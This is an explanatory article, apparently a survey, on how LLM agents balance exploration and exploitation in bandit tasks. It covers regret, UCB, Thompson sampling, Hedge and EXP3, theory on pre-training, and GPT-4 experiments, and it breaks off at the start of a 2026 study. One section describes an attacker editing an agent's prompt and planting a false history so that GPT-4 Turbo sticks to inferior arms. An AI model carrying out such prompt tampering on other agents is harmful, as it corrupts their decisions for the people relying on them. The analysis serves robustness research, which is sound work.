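# Exploration, exploitation and failure against adversaries in LLM agents

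## The choice between exploring and exploiting, and how it is scored

The exploration–exploitation trade-off is a problem in decision theory and machine learning. It arises whenever someone has to choose repeatedly among options and can learn their value only by trying them. Exploration means choosing an option to learn about it, possibly with a worse result in the short term. Exploitation means choosing the option that looks best on the evidence so far. For example, a doctor with two treatments for one disease faces the trade-off with every new patient. The mathematical study of the problem began with clinical trials. William Thompson posed the problem in 1933 and Herbert Robbins later gave it its modern form, as *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) recounts.

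LLM agents face the same problem. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained to continue text. An LLM agent is such a model working in a loop, where it receives observations, chooses actions and receives the results. An agent that picks advertisements, tries out software tools or bids against rivals must decide when to test something unfamiliar and when to stay with what has worked. It may have to do this while conditions change or an opponent studies its behavior.

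### The agent loop

A language model on its own responds to a piece of text and stops. The software around the model, called the harness, turns it into an agent. It writes a prompt, reads an action from the model's reply, carries it out, records the result and writes the next prompt.

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) uses one of the simplest possible loops. The prompt describes a room with five coloured buttons, each of which gives a reward with its own fixed but unknown probability. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible in a given number of presses. The prompt then lists the history so far, such as "blue button, reward 1; green button, reward 0". The model answers with a colour, and the harness draws a reward using that button's probability, adds the result to the history and calls the model again, so a run of 100 rounds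 takes 100 separate calls.

The model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't change between those calls, and its only memory of earlier rounds is what the prompt contains. On each call, it has to work out what it can about the buttons again from that history. Researchers call this in-context learning.

The harness can therefore do part of the learning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave some agents the raw list of presses and others a summary with each button's count and average reward, so the model didn't have to do the arithmetic. They also varied whether the model could reason in writing before it answered, and whether it named one button or gave a probability for each, which the harness then used to pick a button at random. Another setting, the temperature, controls how random the model's output is. At temperature zero the same prompt should always produce the same answer, so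 any exploration has to come from the model's choices rather than from chance.

### The bandit task and regret

The room with buttons is a bandit task, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. The name comes from the example of a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look alike but pay out differently.

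The task leaves out most of what makes real work hard. Because the odds are fixed, pressing a button doesn't affect later rewards, so the agent has no long chain of consequences to plan for. The buttons also share no features that would let it generalise from one to another. But the agent still has to explore, because if it always presses blue, it will never find out whether green is better. Krishnamurthy and colleagues chose the task because it isolates this need to explore, and they regard success at it as a precondition for solving harder decision problems.

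Total reward is a poor score by itself, because some rooms are more generous than others. Regret corrects for this by comparing the agent with a benchmark. For fixed odds, Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, defines it after T rounds as

R(T) = T × μ(best) − Σₜ μ(aₜ)

where μ(a) is the average payout of arm a, and aₜ is the arm the agent chose in round t. Take a room in which one arm pays with probability 0.6 and four arms pay with probability 0.4. Every press of a wrong arm adds 0.2 to the regret, and a press of the right one adds nothing. Over 100 rounds, an agent that presses at random is wrong four times in five and runs up an expected regret of 16. An agent stuck on one wrong arm runs up 20, which is worse than not learning at all.

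That formula needs averages that stay put. Where rewards can follow any pattern, researchers usually count losses instead, and define regret as the agent's total loss minus the loss of the best single action in hindsight:

R(T) = Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ) − minₐ Σₜ ℓₜ(a)

Here ℓₜ(a) is the loss that action a would have brought in round t. The two definitions can disagree even when the odds are fixed. If every arm gives a reward with probability 1/2, every agent has zero regret under the first formula, since no arm is better than another. The second formula compares each agent with the arm that happened to do best, and on average every agent does somewhat worse than that arm. Regret figures from two experiments are therefore comparable only if both used the same benchmark.

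How fast regret grows usually matters more than its size. If it grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the agent is still making mistakes at the same rate. If it grows more slowly, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, and theorists call the agent "no-regret". The label is a little misleading, because the agent's total regret can still rise. An agent with a regret of 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000 rounds would fit the definition. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the no-regret test to language models.

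### What the agent sees, and who sets the rewards

Bandit feedback is the least informative of several kinds of feedback. For example, a news site that shows a reader one headline learns whether the reader clicked on it, but not whether they would have clicked on another. An investor who buys one stock gets full feedback, because they can look up how every other stock did that day. Slivkins also describes cases in between, such as a shop that makes a sale at one price and can infer that the customer would have bought at any lower price too.

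An agent with full feedback and fixed odds has no reason to explore, because it sees every arm's result whichever arm it picks and can follow the best average. An experiment with full feedback can therefore show whether an agent uses evidence sensibly and copes with losses that shift or that an adversary sets, but not whether it explores. Park and colleagues worked mostly with full feedback, so their results and those from the button room bear on different questions.

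How the environment generates rewards matters as much as the feedback the agent receives. Each arm's reward distribution stays fixed in a stationary environment, but can drift or jump in a non-stationary one. Theorists often limit the amount of change, for instance by allowing only a few jumps, because an agent can't learn anything useful from a past that has no bearing on the future.

The adversarial setting makes no assumptions about odds. An imagined adversary picks the losses, and the agent needs a guarantee that holds for any losses it could pick. An oblivious adversary fills in the whole table of losses before the first round. It may know exactly how the agent's algorithm works, but it never reacts to what happens. An adaptive adversary bases its next move on the agent's past behaviour. It need not be hostile, or even a single party. Slivkins's examples include bidders who adjust as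 they get to know a repeated auction, and website visitors who get used to a new layout and come to dislike the old one.

Regret is a less reliable score when the odds are not fixed, which matters for interpreting almost every experiment on changing or hostile environments. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 every round and the other gives 0, until they swap halfway through 100 rounds. An agent that stays on the first arm earns 50 and misses every reward in the second half. It still has zero regret, because regret here compares the agent with the best single arm, and each arm earns 50 over the full 100 rounds.

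Regret is harder to interpret against an adaptive adversary. Suppose an agent always plays arm 1, and the adversary responds by making arm 2 look attractive throughout. The agent then has regret for not having played arm 2. But if it had played arm 2, the adversary might have made arm 1 the better one, so the comparison may be with a history that would never have occurred. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argued that the standard definition is inadequate here and proposed policy regret. It compares the agent's loss with what the agent would have lost by playing one action from the start, given how the adversary would have responded to that action. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) goes further and denies that ordinary regret has any natural interpretation against an adaptive opponent. Slivkins defends ordinary regret where the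 agent's choices hardly affect the best arm's total, and for its uses in the theory of repeated games. Even on his view, low regret is weak evidence that an agent handled a responsive opponent well.

### The algorithms that serve as baselines

Experimenters judge LLM agents against a handful of standard algorithms, all of them short enough to describe in a few lines.

Greedy tries each arm once and from then on picks the arm with the highest average reward so far. It never explores on purpose.

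Epsilon-greedy does the same, except that in each round, with a small probability ε, it picks an arm at random. With ε fixed at 0.1, its regret in the five-button room above grows by at least 0.016 per round forever, because a tenth of its presses are random. Shrinking ε over time slows the growth of regret to roughly T^(2/3). The random presses still don't depend on past results, so an arm that has done badly fifty times gets as many of them as an arm that has done badly once.

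UCB ("upper confidence bound") directs its exploration by scoring each arm and picking the highest score. The score is the arm's average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks the more the arm is tried. In the version that Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran, the bonus is √(1/n) after n tries. An arm that failed on its only try scores 0 + 1 = 1, while an arm that has averaged 0.6 over 16 tries scores 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85, so UCB tries the failed arm again. Textbooks call this optimism under uncertainty. It works because trying a neglected arm either shows that the arm is good or lowers its bonus, so that UCB waits longer before trying it again.

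Thompson sampling explores through random draws. It starts with a belief about each arm's payout probability, for instance that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and updates that belief by Bayes' rule after each result. In every round it draws one value per arm at random from these beliefs and picks the arm with the highest draw. With the uniform starting belief, an arm that has failed once still has a 16% chance of a draw above 0.6, so it will be picked again at times, but less often if it keeps failing.

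UCB and Thompson sampling both keep regret to the order of √(KT log T) for K arms and T rounds, which is close to the best that any algorithm can guarantee. When the number of rounds grows a hundredfold, regret proportional to √T grows tenfold, regret proportional to T^(2/3) grows about 22-fold, and regret proportional to T grows a hundredfold.

All of this assumes that nobody is working against the algorithm. UCB is deterministic apart from ties, so anyone who knows its rule and its history can compute its next choice. Slivkins uses this fact to show how an adversary can defeat any deterministic algorithm, even one with full feedback. In each round, the adversary assigns a loss of 1 to the arm the algorithm is about to choose and 0 to all the others. Over T rounds the algorithm's total loss is T, but those losses are divided among K arms, so at least one arm has a total loss of no more than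 T/K. With five arms and 100 rounds, the algorithm's total loss is 100 and the best arm's is at most 20. In principle, the argument also applies to a language model at temperature zero, provided that its output is repeatable.

The defence is to randomise, so that an adversary who knows the probabilities still can't know the draw. Hedge, the basic method for full feedback, works like this:

1. Give every arm a weight of 1.
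2. In each round, choose an arm at random with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Look at the losses of all the arms, and multiply each arm's weight by (1 − ε) raised to the power of its loss.

With two arms and ε = 0.1, an arm with ten more losses than the other has about 35% of the other's weight, so Hedge still picks it about one time in four. Hedge's regret grows no faster than √(T log K), whatever losses the adversary sets.

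Hedge belongs to a family of algorithms called follow-the-regularized-leader. The "leader" is the action with the lowest total loss so far, and an algorithm that always chose it would be the full-feedback version of Greedy. The regularized method adds a penalty for concentrating probability on one action, so it favours the leader without always choosing it. Hedge uses a penalty based on entropy. A related method, follow-the-perturbed-leader, adds random noise to the total losses and picks the action with the lowest noisy total.

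EXP3 adapts Hedge to bandit feedback, where only the chosen arm's loss is visible. It estimates that arm's loss as the observed loss divided by the probability of choosing the arm, and it estimates every other arm's loss as zero. For example, if EXP3 picks an arm with probability 0.1 and sees a loss of 1, it records a loss of 10. It picks that arm only one time in ten and records zero otherwise, so the estimate is right on average. EXP3 then runs Hedge on the estimates. *Online Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, gives EXP3's regret as on the order of √(TK ln K). Seeing only one arm per round makes the regret larger than Hedge's by a factor of about √K.

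### How Greedy fails: five arms, one try each

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also use the five-button room with payout probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 as their main test, which shows how an agent that does not explore goes wrong.

Greedy presses each button once. The best button pays nothing on that first press with probability 0.4. At least one of the other four pays with probability 1 − 0.6^4, or about 0.87. If both things happen, the best button has an average of zero and some other button has an average above zero. From then on Greedy presses only buttons that have paid at least once. The average of such a button can sink a long way, but it can't reach zero, because the one success stays in the record. The best button's average can't rise either, because nobody presses it. Greedy therefore never returns to it, however long the task runs. The chance of this is

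0.4 × (1 − 0.6^4) ≈ 0.35

or about 35%, before Greedy has made a single real decision.

That figure is a minimum, because Greedy can also stop choosing the best button after later bad luck. That button may succeed at first, then fail a few times and drop below another whose average happens to hold up. Krishnamurthy and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of Greedy, each 100 rounds long, and in 48% of them it never chose the best button in the second half. On the same task the figure was 2% for UCB and 1% for Thompson sampling. The researchers call a run a suffix failure if the agent never chooses the best option again after some point, and they looked for the same pattern in language models.

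A bigger gap between the arms makes the failure rarer but doesn't eliminate it. With four arms whose average rewards are 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, the chance of failure is still at least about 14%, and Greedy failed in 19% of the simulated runs. Trying each arm several times at the start also helps, but the chance of failure falls no faster than 1/√n for n initial tries, so four times as many tries can at best roughly halve it.

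### Why each setting calls for different behaviour

When the odds are fixed, an agent should settle on one arm once the evidence for it is strong, because further tests of the others are mostly wasted, but it takes skill not to settle too early.

The same habit becomes a handicap when the odds change. Suppose Greedy's favourite arm has given a reward on 60 of 100 presses, the other arm has averaged 0.4, and the favourite's odds then drop to 0.2. Greedy compares averages over the whole record, so it needs about 100 more presses before the favourite's average falls below 0.4. If the good spell had lasted 1,000 rounds, the correction would take about another 1,000. The standard forms of UCB and Thompson sampling share this weakness because they also give old and new results equal weight. (Psychologists call it perseveration when a person or an animal keeps choosing an option after it has stopped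 being the best.) It can be worse when the neglected arm improves while the favourite stays the same, because Greedy no longer presses the neglected arm and so cannot detect the change. An agent in a changing environment has to discount old evidence and keep running tests that would be pointless under fixed odds.

Against an opponent who can predict the agent, settling on one action is a mistake even when that action has the best record. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who has learned that Paper wins and plays it every time will soon lose to Scissors. The safe choice is a mixed strategy, which picks actions at random with set probabilities, here one third each. Game theorists measure how far a player falls short of this by its exploitability, which is how much a best-responding opponent gains over that opponent's equilibrium payoff.

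bayesianbandits' *Adversarial Bandits*, a demonstration in the documentation of a Python library, puts numbers on the contrast by running UCB and a variant of EXP3 at rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The first opponent tracked the player's last 20 moves and usually played the counter to the commonest. Over 5,000 rounds UCB finished at −288, the EXP3 variant at +90 and a uniformly random player at +92. The second opponent never adapted and played Rock 70% of the time. Over 2,000 rounds UCB learned to play Paper without exception and scored 1,208, while the EXP3 variant was still playing Paper only about 70% of the time at the end and scored 750.

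These are single runs of a teaching example, so small differences in score mean little. A uniformly random player has an expected score of zero against any opponent, so its +92 is luck, and the EXP3 variant's +90 doesn't show skill. UCB's −288 is too large to attribute to chance. The EXP3 variant gave up 458 points against the Rock player by staying unpredictable, which had no benefit because the Rock player doesn't respond to its opponent's moves.

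## What can be proved about agents facing chance and adversaries

An adversary that can compute a deterministic algorithm's next choice can make the algorithm's regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Randomising protects an agent only if it doesn't choose any one action with too high a probability, and a short calculation gives the limit.

### Why a predictable agent loses

Park and colleagues built a simple adversary to test GPT-4. In each round, the agent commits to a probability for each of two actions. The adversary sees these probabilities, but not which action will be drawn, and assigns a loss of 10 to the more probable action and 0 to the other.

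Suppose the agent plays its favourite with probability pₜ in round t. Its expected loss in that round is 10pₜ, so over T rounds it expects to lose 10 × Σₜ pₜ. Exactly one action carries a loss of 10 in each round, so the total losses of the two actions add up to 10T, and the better action has a total of at most 5T. Subtracting this from the agent's loss gives

R(T) ≥ 10 × Σₜ (pₜ − 1/2)

An agent that plays its favourite action with probability 0.8 in every round has an expected loss of 800 over 100 rounds, while the better action loses at most 500. Its regret is therefore at least 300, and at least 30,000 over 10,000 rounds. If the agent never changes its favourite, the other action loses nothing and the regret over 100 rounds rises to 800.

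The calculation does not depend on how the agent chooses its probabilities, so it applies to a formula, a person or a language model. Against this adversary, an agent can be no-regret only if its average lean, pₜ − 1/2, shrinks towards zero.

Flipping a fair coin in every round doesn't solve the problem either. It makes the bound above zero, but an adversary can put every loss on the same action. The agent then expects to lose 500 over 100 rounds, while the other action loses nothing. A no-regret agent has to choose the actions with nearly equal probability while their total losses are similar, and shift away from an action whose losses grow larger.

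### What Hedge and EXP3 guarantee

Hedge does both. If we write 1 − ε, the factor by which it shrinks an arm's weight for each unit of loss, as e^(−η), then an arm with total loss L has a weight of e^(−ηL), and η is called the learning rate. For losses between 0 and 1, the proof of Hedge's guarantee follows the sum of all the weights:

1. The sum starts at K, because each of the K arms has a weight of 1. It can't end below the weight of the best arm, e^(−ηL*), where L* is that arm's total loss.
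2. In each round, the logarithm of the sum falls by at least η times Hedge's expected loss, minus a small correction of η²/8. (This step uses Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities.)
3. If Hedge loses a lot, the sum must therefore become small, which is possible only if the best arm has lost a lot too. Rearranging gives R(T) ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8.

Raising the learning rate η increases the second term and shrinks the first. The bound is smallest at η = √(8 ln K / T), where the regret is at most √(T ln K / 2). The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a looser bound of √(2T ln K).

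With losses between 0 and 10, the bounds are ten times larger. For two actions and 100 rounds, the tighter bound on regret is about 59 and the textbook bound is about 118, while the agent that plays its favourite action with probability 0.8 has a regret of at least 300. Against Park and colleagues' adversary, Hedge's regret over 100 rounds is only about 29. Hedge starts by playing each action with equal probability. The adversary gives one action a loss of 10, which reduces its weight by about a fifth, so Hedge plays the other with a probability of about 0.56. The adversary then gives that other action a loss of 10, which makes the weights equal again.

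EXP3 uses estimated losses, which can be much larger than the real ones. The proof of its regret bound involves the squares of these estimates, which add a factor of K to the second term. The bound becomes (ln K)/η + ηKT/2. With the best learning rate, this equals √(2TK ln K), or about 167 in the same example. The bound applies to EXP3's average regret when the adversary fixes the losses in advance. A single run can have much higher regret because the estimates are noisy.

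Both guarantees rest on conditions that are easy to overlook:

- The losses must lie within a known range.
- The learning rate above requires the number of rounds in advance. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) describes versions of Hedge that keep the same order of regret without it, for instance by lowering the learning rate as the rounds go by.
- The adversary must not see the draw before it sets the losses. If it did, it could hit the chosen action every time, and Hedge would do as badly as a deterministic algorithm.

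No algorithm can achieve worst-case regret of a lower order than √(T ln K), according to the same paper. Hedge is therefore a fair standard for a language model that faces an adversary and receives full feedback.

### Why pre-training might lead to low regret

Park and colleagues found that GPT-4's regret grew slowly on many sequences of losses, even though nobody programs Hedge into a language model. They proposed a theory of how this could result from pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents.

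In one example, a text about a film service lists a user's clicks: three on film A, eight on film B and five on film C. It then gives the user's favourite film from a survey, which is B. The clicks are a noisy sign of what the user likes, while the survey answer comes from the user's real preferences, which appear nowhere in the text. A model that learns to predict the answer from the clicks has to learn how far to trust noisy evidence.

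The theorem generalises this example, and it needs four assumptions:

1. Behind every training text is a hidden list of true losses, one for each action, which stays fixed throughout the text. The losses that the text reports are noisy copies of it.
2. The text also names an action, and this is the best one for the hidden losses. Its choice depends on those losses alone, not on the noise in the reported ones.
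3. The hidden losses and the noise both follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. Park and colleagues can relax this for the hidden losses.
4. The model is flexible enough to represent the ideal predictor, and training actually finds it.

The ideal predictor gives each action the probability that it is the best one, given the reported losses. Suppose that the hidden losses have mean 0 and variance 1, and that the noise also has variance 1. After t reports that add up to S for some action, Bayes' rule gives that action's true loss a mean of S/(t + 1) and a standard deviation of 1/√(t + 1). Drawing a value for each action from these distributions and picking the lowest gives the same choice as adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of √(t + 1) to each total S and picking the lowest. The second procedure is follow-the-perturbed-leader, a known no-regret algorithm. After 99 rounds,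 the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and the algorithm still picks an action about 24% of the time when its total loss is 10 higher than that of the only other action.

Economists use nearly the same rule, called quantal response, to describe people who usually choose the best option but sometimes make mistakes. A model trained on such people's choices could therefore learn an algorithm that copes with adversaries, even if its training data contained only fixed situations.

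Without the noise, the agent follows the leader, and *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) gives a sequence of alternating losses on which that rule has a regret of about T/2. At temperature zero, a model that fitted the theory perfectly would always name the most probable action. With two actions and the symmetric beliefs in the example, this is the leader, so a developer who ran the model at that setting would remove the protection the noise provides.

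Park and colleagues call their explanation "hypothetical by nature" because OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained models such as GPT-4. They also say that the assumptions may not hold for such models in general, and that labels naming the best action may be wrong or missing. I find the fourth assumption the hardest to accept. Under Gaussian noise every history of losses is possible, so an ideal predictor has to be right about all of them, including the strange ones an adversary produces. A real model trained on a finite number of texts has seen few or none of these strange histories, and its training doesn't guarantee that it will apply the right formula to them.

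Their own check fits this worry. In 2024 they used GPT-4's choices to estimate the amount of noise, then applied the resulting formula to predict its behaviour on other problems. The predictions were good where GPT-4's regret grew slowly but poor on the sequences where it did badly, which are the cases where a guarantee would have been useful.

### Transformers that learn to imitate Thompson sampling

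The missing training data is less of a problem if researchers create the data themselves. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, only on decision problems. For the bandit version, they generated random five-armed tasks. Each training example paired a record of arms tried and rewards received with a label, the arm with the highest true average reward. The network learned to predict the label from the record.

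At test time, the record started empty. In each round, the network gave a probability for each arm, drew an arm at random according to these probabilities, and added the result to the record. Over 500 rounds, its regret on 200 new tasks matched that of UCB and Thompson sampling.

The network explores, although its training did not reward exploration, because a short record leaves the best arm uncertain. It therefore spreads its predicted probabilities over several arms and draws different ones. As the record grows, the probabilities concentrate on one arm. Thompson sampling also chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best, and Lee and colleagues proved that the network is equivalent to Thompson sampling if it fits its training distribution exactly. With a small change to the training, the result also covers problems in which actions have longer-term consequences.

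The network can outperform the algorithm that collected its training records. In one experiment, the arms' rewards depended on a few shared features. The Thompson sampling algorithm that produced the records did not use these features, but the network learned to, because its training labels gave the best arm rather than the arm Thompson sampling had picked. For 1,000 arms described by 10 features, using the features lowers the regret bound from the order of √(1000T) to the order of 10√T, a reduction of about two thirds.

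All of this depends on the training distribution. If no task is more than C times as likely at test time as in training, the average regret at test time is at most C times the average regret in training. For a bandit with K arms and T rounds, this gives a bound of order C√(KT). With five arms, 100 rounds and C = 5, C√(KT) is about 112, already more than 100, the most regret any agent can have when rewards lie between 0 and 1. If a kind of task that appears at test time never occurred in training, C is infinite and there is no bound.

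A task whose odds reverse halfway differs from the training tasks, which were all fixed. A perfect imitator of Thompson sampling would also share its weakness of giving old and new results equal weight. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey work on agents with fixed weights in changing environments. They argue that good results on unfamiliar tasks don't show that an agent can recognise when part of its record is out of date, and they list a theory of limited and outdated context among the open problems.

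The proof also requires that whoever chose the arms in a record knew no more than the record shows. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023), which treats this method as one case of a more general framework, finds that when this condition fails, what a network learns can depend on the algorithm that produced its records. When Lee and colleagues added records from experts who already knew the best arm, the network began to behave like a rule that avoids arms with little evidence behind them.

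That caution is sensible when the record comes from an expert. It could be harmful when the agent writes the record itself, because the agent might treat its own early choices as expert advice and stop exploring. Human writing is full of choices by people who knew more than they wrote down, so this condition is unlikely to hold for an ordinary language model.

### An attacker who can edit the prompt

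So far the adversary has controlled only the losses, but an LLM agent's whole memory of the task is text that somebody could also tamper with. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to prove in *Beyond Numeric Rewards* that this vulnerability makes a language model unsafe as the sole decision-maker.

The setting is dueling bandits, in which the agent picks two arms per round and learns only which of them won. The proof assumes that the best arm beats any other with probability 1/2 + g and that all other pairs are evenly matched. When the agent picks a duel that includes the best arm, the attacker edits the prompt, with probability q, so that this arm drops out. The attacker can do so at most Φ times, and each success adds at least g to the agent's regret.

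To finish the proof, Xia and colleagues estimate how often the agent picks the best arm by assuming that, at its worst, a language model chooses pairs uniformly at random. A random pair includes the best of K arms with probability 2/K, so the attacker has about 2T/K opportunities over T rounds. They conclude that regret is at least on the order of min(Φ, T/K).

Because of this assumption, the theorem doesn't show that the attack does any damage. An agent that picks pairs at random has linear regret even without an attacker. With five arms, g = 0.1 and 1,000 rounds, it leaves out the best arm in about 600 rounds and has a regret of about 60, even if we count only the regret of the better arm in each pair. The proof's bound for the same case is at most 40, whatever the attacker's budget.

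The proof also misuses Jensen's inequality. It replaces the average of the smaller of two numbers, the attacker's opportunities and its budget, with the smaller of their averages, but the inequality runs the other way. For example, an attacker with a budget of one and an equal chance of zero or two opportunities can attack 0.5 times on average, while the smaller of the averages is 1. The theorem's conclusion still holds for the random agent, because that agent's regret is linear even without an attack.

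Random choice also describes the models poorly. With the same prompt, GPT-4 Turbo consistently included the best arm in its duels when the arms had a clear ranking, and it beat the conventional algorithms on the measure of regret that counts only the better arm in each duel. An agent can also do worse than random choice. In the example above, an agent that never picks the best arm has a regret of 100, against 60 for the random one. GPT-4 Turbo got stuck on inferior arms when the researchers added a false history in which every inferior arm had beaten the best one ten times. These results are from 2024, and current models may behave differently.

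A simpler argument needs no assumption about the agent. The attacker can't run out of attacks during the first Φ rounds. In each of those rounds, the agent either leaves out the best arm, which adds at least g to regret, or includes it and loses it with probability q, which adds at least qg on average. Expected regret is therefore at least qg times the smaller of Φ and T. This is stronger than the original theorem, but it measures the attacker's power, since it holds for every agent whose duels the attacker can change, whether or not the agent uses a language model. A budget proportional to T forces regret linear in T, while a budget of √T forces only regret of order √T.

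Tampering also harms conventional algorithms. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (2021) reports that when an adversary corrupts otherwise random losses by a total of C, the known regret bound for a version of Hedge grows by a term of order C. An attacker who edits a language model's prompt can change its goal as well as its data, whereas one who feeds Hedge false losses can't change its rule for using them. Xia and colleagues propose LEAD, which combines a language model with a conventional algorithm. Their main reason is that language models struggle to settle on the best arm, but they also want LEAD to withstand edited prompts.

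### What this means for a commercial model

The theorems about pre-training are hard to apply to a commercial model, because their conditions concern the training data and a buyer usually sees little besides the model's replies. Nobody outside the company can work out C or check whether the actions named in the texts were the best ones. Developers also train their models further after pre-training, for example to follow instructions, and this can change how a model chooses. Lee and colleagues leave open what their results mean for such models. Their theorem and Park and colleagues' theorem show that training on predictions can produce a good decision-maker, but neither is a reason to expect a particular product to be one.

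The calculation about leaning towards one action is more useful because it needs only the agent's action probabilities. A tester can estimate these by sending the same prompt many times, and can then act as the adversary. If the model keeps choosing its most likely action with probability 0.8, its regret will be high however it was trained.

Good results are harder to interpret. "No-regret" is a claim about every possible sequence of losses over an unlimited number of rounds, so low regret on a hundred sequences doesn't establish it. The next adversary may use a pattern that none of the hundred contained. Hedge's guarantee doesn't cover a model that is only told to use Hedge, because the model may get the weights wrong or fail to sample options with the right probabilities. The guarantee does apply if the harness computes the weights and does the sampling, but only to the choice among the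 options the harness lists.

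## Experiments with fixed odds

Researchers have to test whether a commercial model explores, because proofs don't settle the question. Tests with fixed odds are the easiest to start with, because if an agent settles on a worse option, a change in the environment can't be the reason.

### GPT-4 in the five-button room

Most later work starts from an experiment that Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran in 2024. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all from 2023, to choose repeatedly among five buttons in an imagined room. One button gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. To find out whether failures came from the model or the prompt, they built the prompt from five two-way choices, which gives 32 designs. The prompt described either a room with buttons or a service that shows advertisements, and its wording was either neutral or hinted that the agent should balance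 exploration and exploitation. It gave the history raw or summarised, and asked for either a single option or a probability for each. The model either answered at once or reasoned in writing first (chain of thought).

The advertisements and the hint might help by steering the model towards bandit algorithms in its training data. Probabilities could help a model that can identify a good mix of choices but can't draw from it at random.

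The main runs lasted 100 rounds. The researchers repeated each GPT-3.5 configuration 20 times. GPT-4 cost about ten times as much, so they ran ten representative configurations ten times each.

The basic prompt has the buttons, neutral wording, the raw list, a single answer and no reasoning. With that prompt at temperature zero, GPT-4 had a suffix failure in five of ten runs, meaning it never pressed the best button in the second half of the run. In a longer check with 20 runs of 500 rounds each, over 60% of runs had suffix failures. Greedy's suffix failure rate over 100 rounds is 48%.

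In some runs GPT-4 pressed the best button only a few times, and in the rest it found that button early and pressed little else. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse, often much worse.

### Why counting rewards was not enough

Total reward is too noisy to compare agents at this scale. An agent that always presses the best button would average 60 rewards in 100 rounds, and one that never presses it would average 40. UCB collected about 51 in its median run and Greedy about 48, a difference of three. Chance in the payouts alone gives a single run's total a standard deviation of about five. If half the runs stick to the best button and half to a wrong one, the average of ten runs has a standard error of more than three rewards.

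With the basic prompt, GPT-4 collected about 53 rewards in its median run, more than UCB did, even though half of its runs had abandoned the best button.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore scored the choices instead of the payouts, with two diagnostics.

The suffix failure frequency at round t is the share of runs in which the agent never chooses the best option from round t to the end. The reported values set t at the halfway point. An agent that never chooses the best option in the second half of a run is unlikely to start choosing it if the run continues.

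The second diagnostic detects the opposite fault, in which the agent keeps choosing all the options about equally often. The score is the share of rounds that went to the least-chosen option, averaged over the runs and multiplied by the number of options, so that perfectly even choice scores 1. A high score is normal early on but should then fall. After 100 rounds, Thompson sampling scores 0.28, UCB 0.18 and Greedy 0.05.

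An agent can pass both tests and still do badly. If it pressed a wrong button nine times in ten and the best one the rest of the time, it would have no suffix failures and a near-zero score for evenness. The tests can therefore detect failure, but passing them doesn't prove success. The researchers also looked at rewards and longer runs before concluding that an agent had succeeded.

### The prompt that worked

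| Agent | Suffix failures | Evenness of choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 |
| Basic prompt plus reasoning | 50% | 0.09 |
| Basic prompt plus summary | 60% | 0.07 |
| Basic prompt plus hint | 70% | 0.05 |
| Basic prompt plus probabilities | 0% | 0.41 |
| Hint, summary and reasoning | 30% | 0.09 |
| Hint, summary, reasoning and probabilities | 0% | 0.49 |
| Hint, summary, reasoning and a reminder to reason | 0% | 0.33 |
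| UCB | 2% | 0.18 |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 |

No single addition to the prompt fixed GPT-4's behavior. Asking for probabilities removed the suffix failures, but GPT-4 then chose almost uniformly among the buttons. In longer runs of 200 rounds with prompts of this kind, it still hadn't dropped the poor buttons, and it earned clearly less than the standard algorithms.

The only configuration that passed both tests combined the hint, the summary and written reasoning at temperature zero. Its message also ended with a second request to reason, because GPT-4 often skipped the reasoning without that reminder. GPT-4's choices in this configuration looked much like those of Thompson sampling.

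Ten runs is a small sample, though. Three of the ten runs without the reminder failed, but even if the reminder made no difference, all three failures would be in that group about one time in ten. The researchers therefore tested the successful prompt again in 40 runs of 200 rounds, and found a suffix failure in only one. When they replaced the summary with a raw history, five runs failed. They concluded that the summary was essential, but a split of five to one in that direction would also happen by chance about one time in ten.

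Park and colleagues provide some support, having later tested agents in the same room scenario. Krishnamurthy and colleagues report that both GPT-4 and GPT-4o succeeded in those tests when they could reason, gave probabilities and saw a history rescaled the way EXP3 rescales its losses. Without the rescaling, GPT-4 spread its choices too evenly and GPT-4o had suffix failures. In both groups' experiments, the successful agents had software that processed the history for them.

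The failures also had more than one cause. With a summary but no reasoning, GPT-4 chose the button with the highest average in 99% of rounds, so it behaved almost exactly like Greedy. With the raw list, it chose that button in only 52% of rounds but still stuck to single buttons for long stretches. On the easier task, with four buttons and a gap of 0.5, GPT-4 avoided suffix failures with most prompts. It still mostly chose the button with the highest average, which usually works when luck plays a small part.

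A quicker test would show an agent one ready-made history and ask for one choice. The researchers tried this with GPT-3.5 and found the results hard to interpret, because even a sound algorithm behaves differently depending on the history it is given. UCB picked the least-tried button in 46% of histories produced by random pressing and in 9% of those produced by UCB itself.

### Newer models that stay where they first succeed

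When they have to answer immediately, some newer models stick to their choices at least as much as the 2023 version of GPT-4 did. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek in a game about a space explorer who looks for gold on Planet X or Planet Y. They ran each condition 200 times, with 100 rounds per run.

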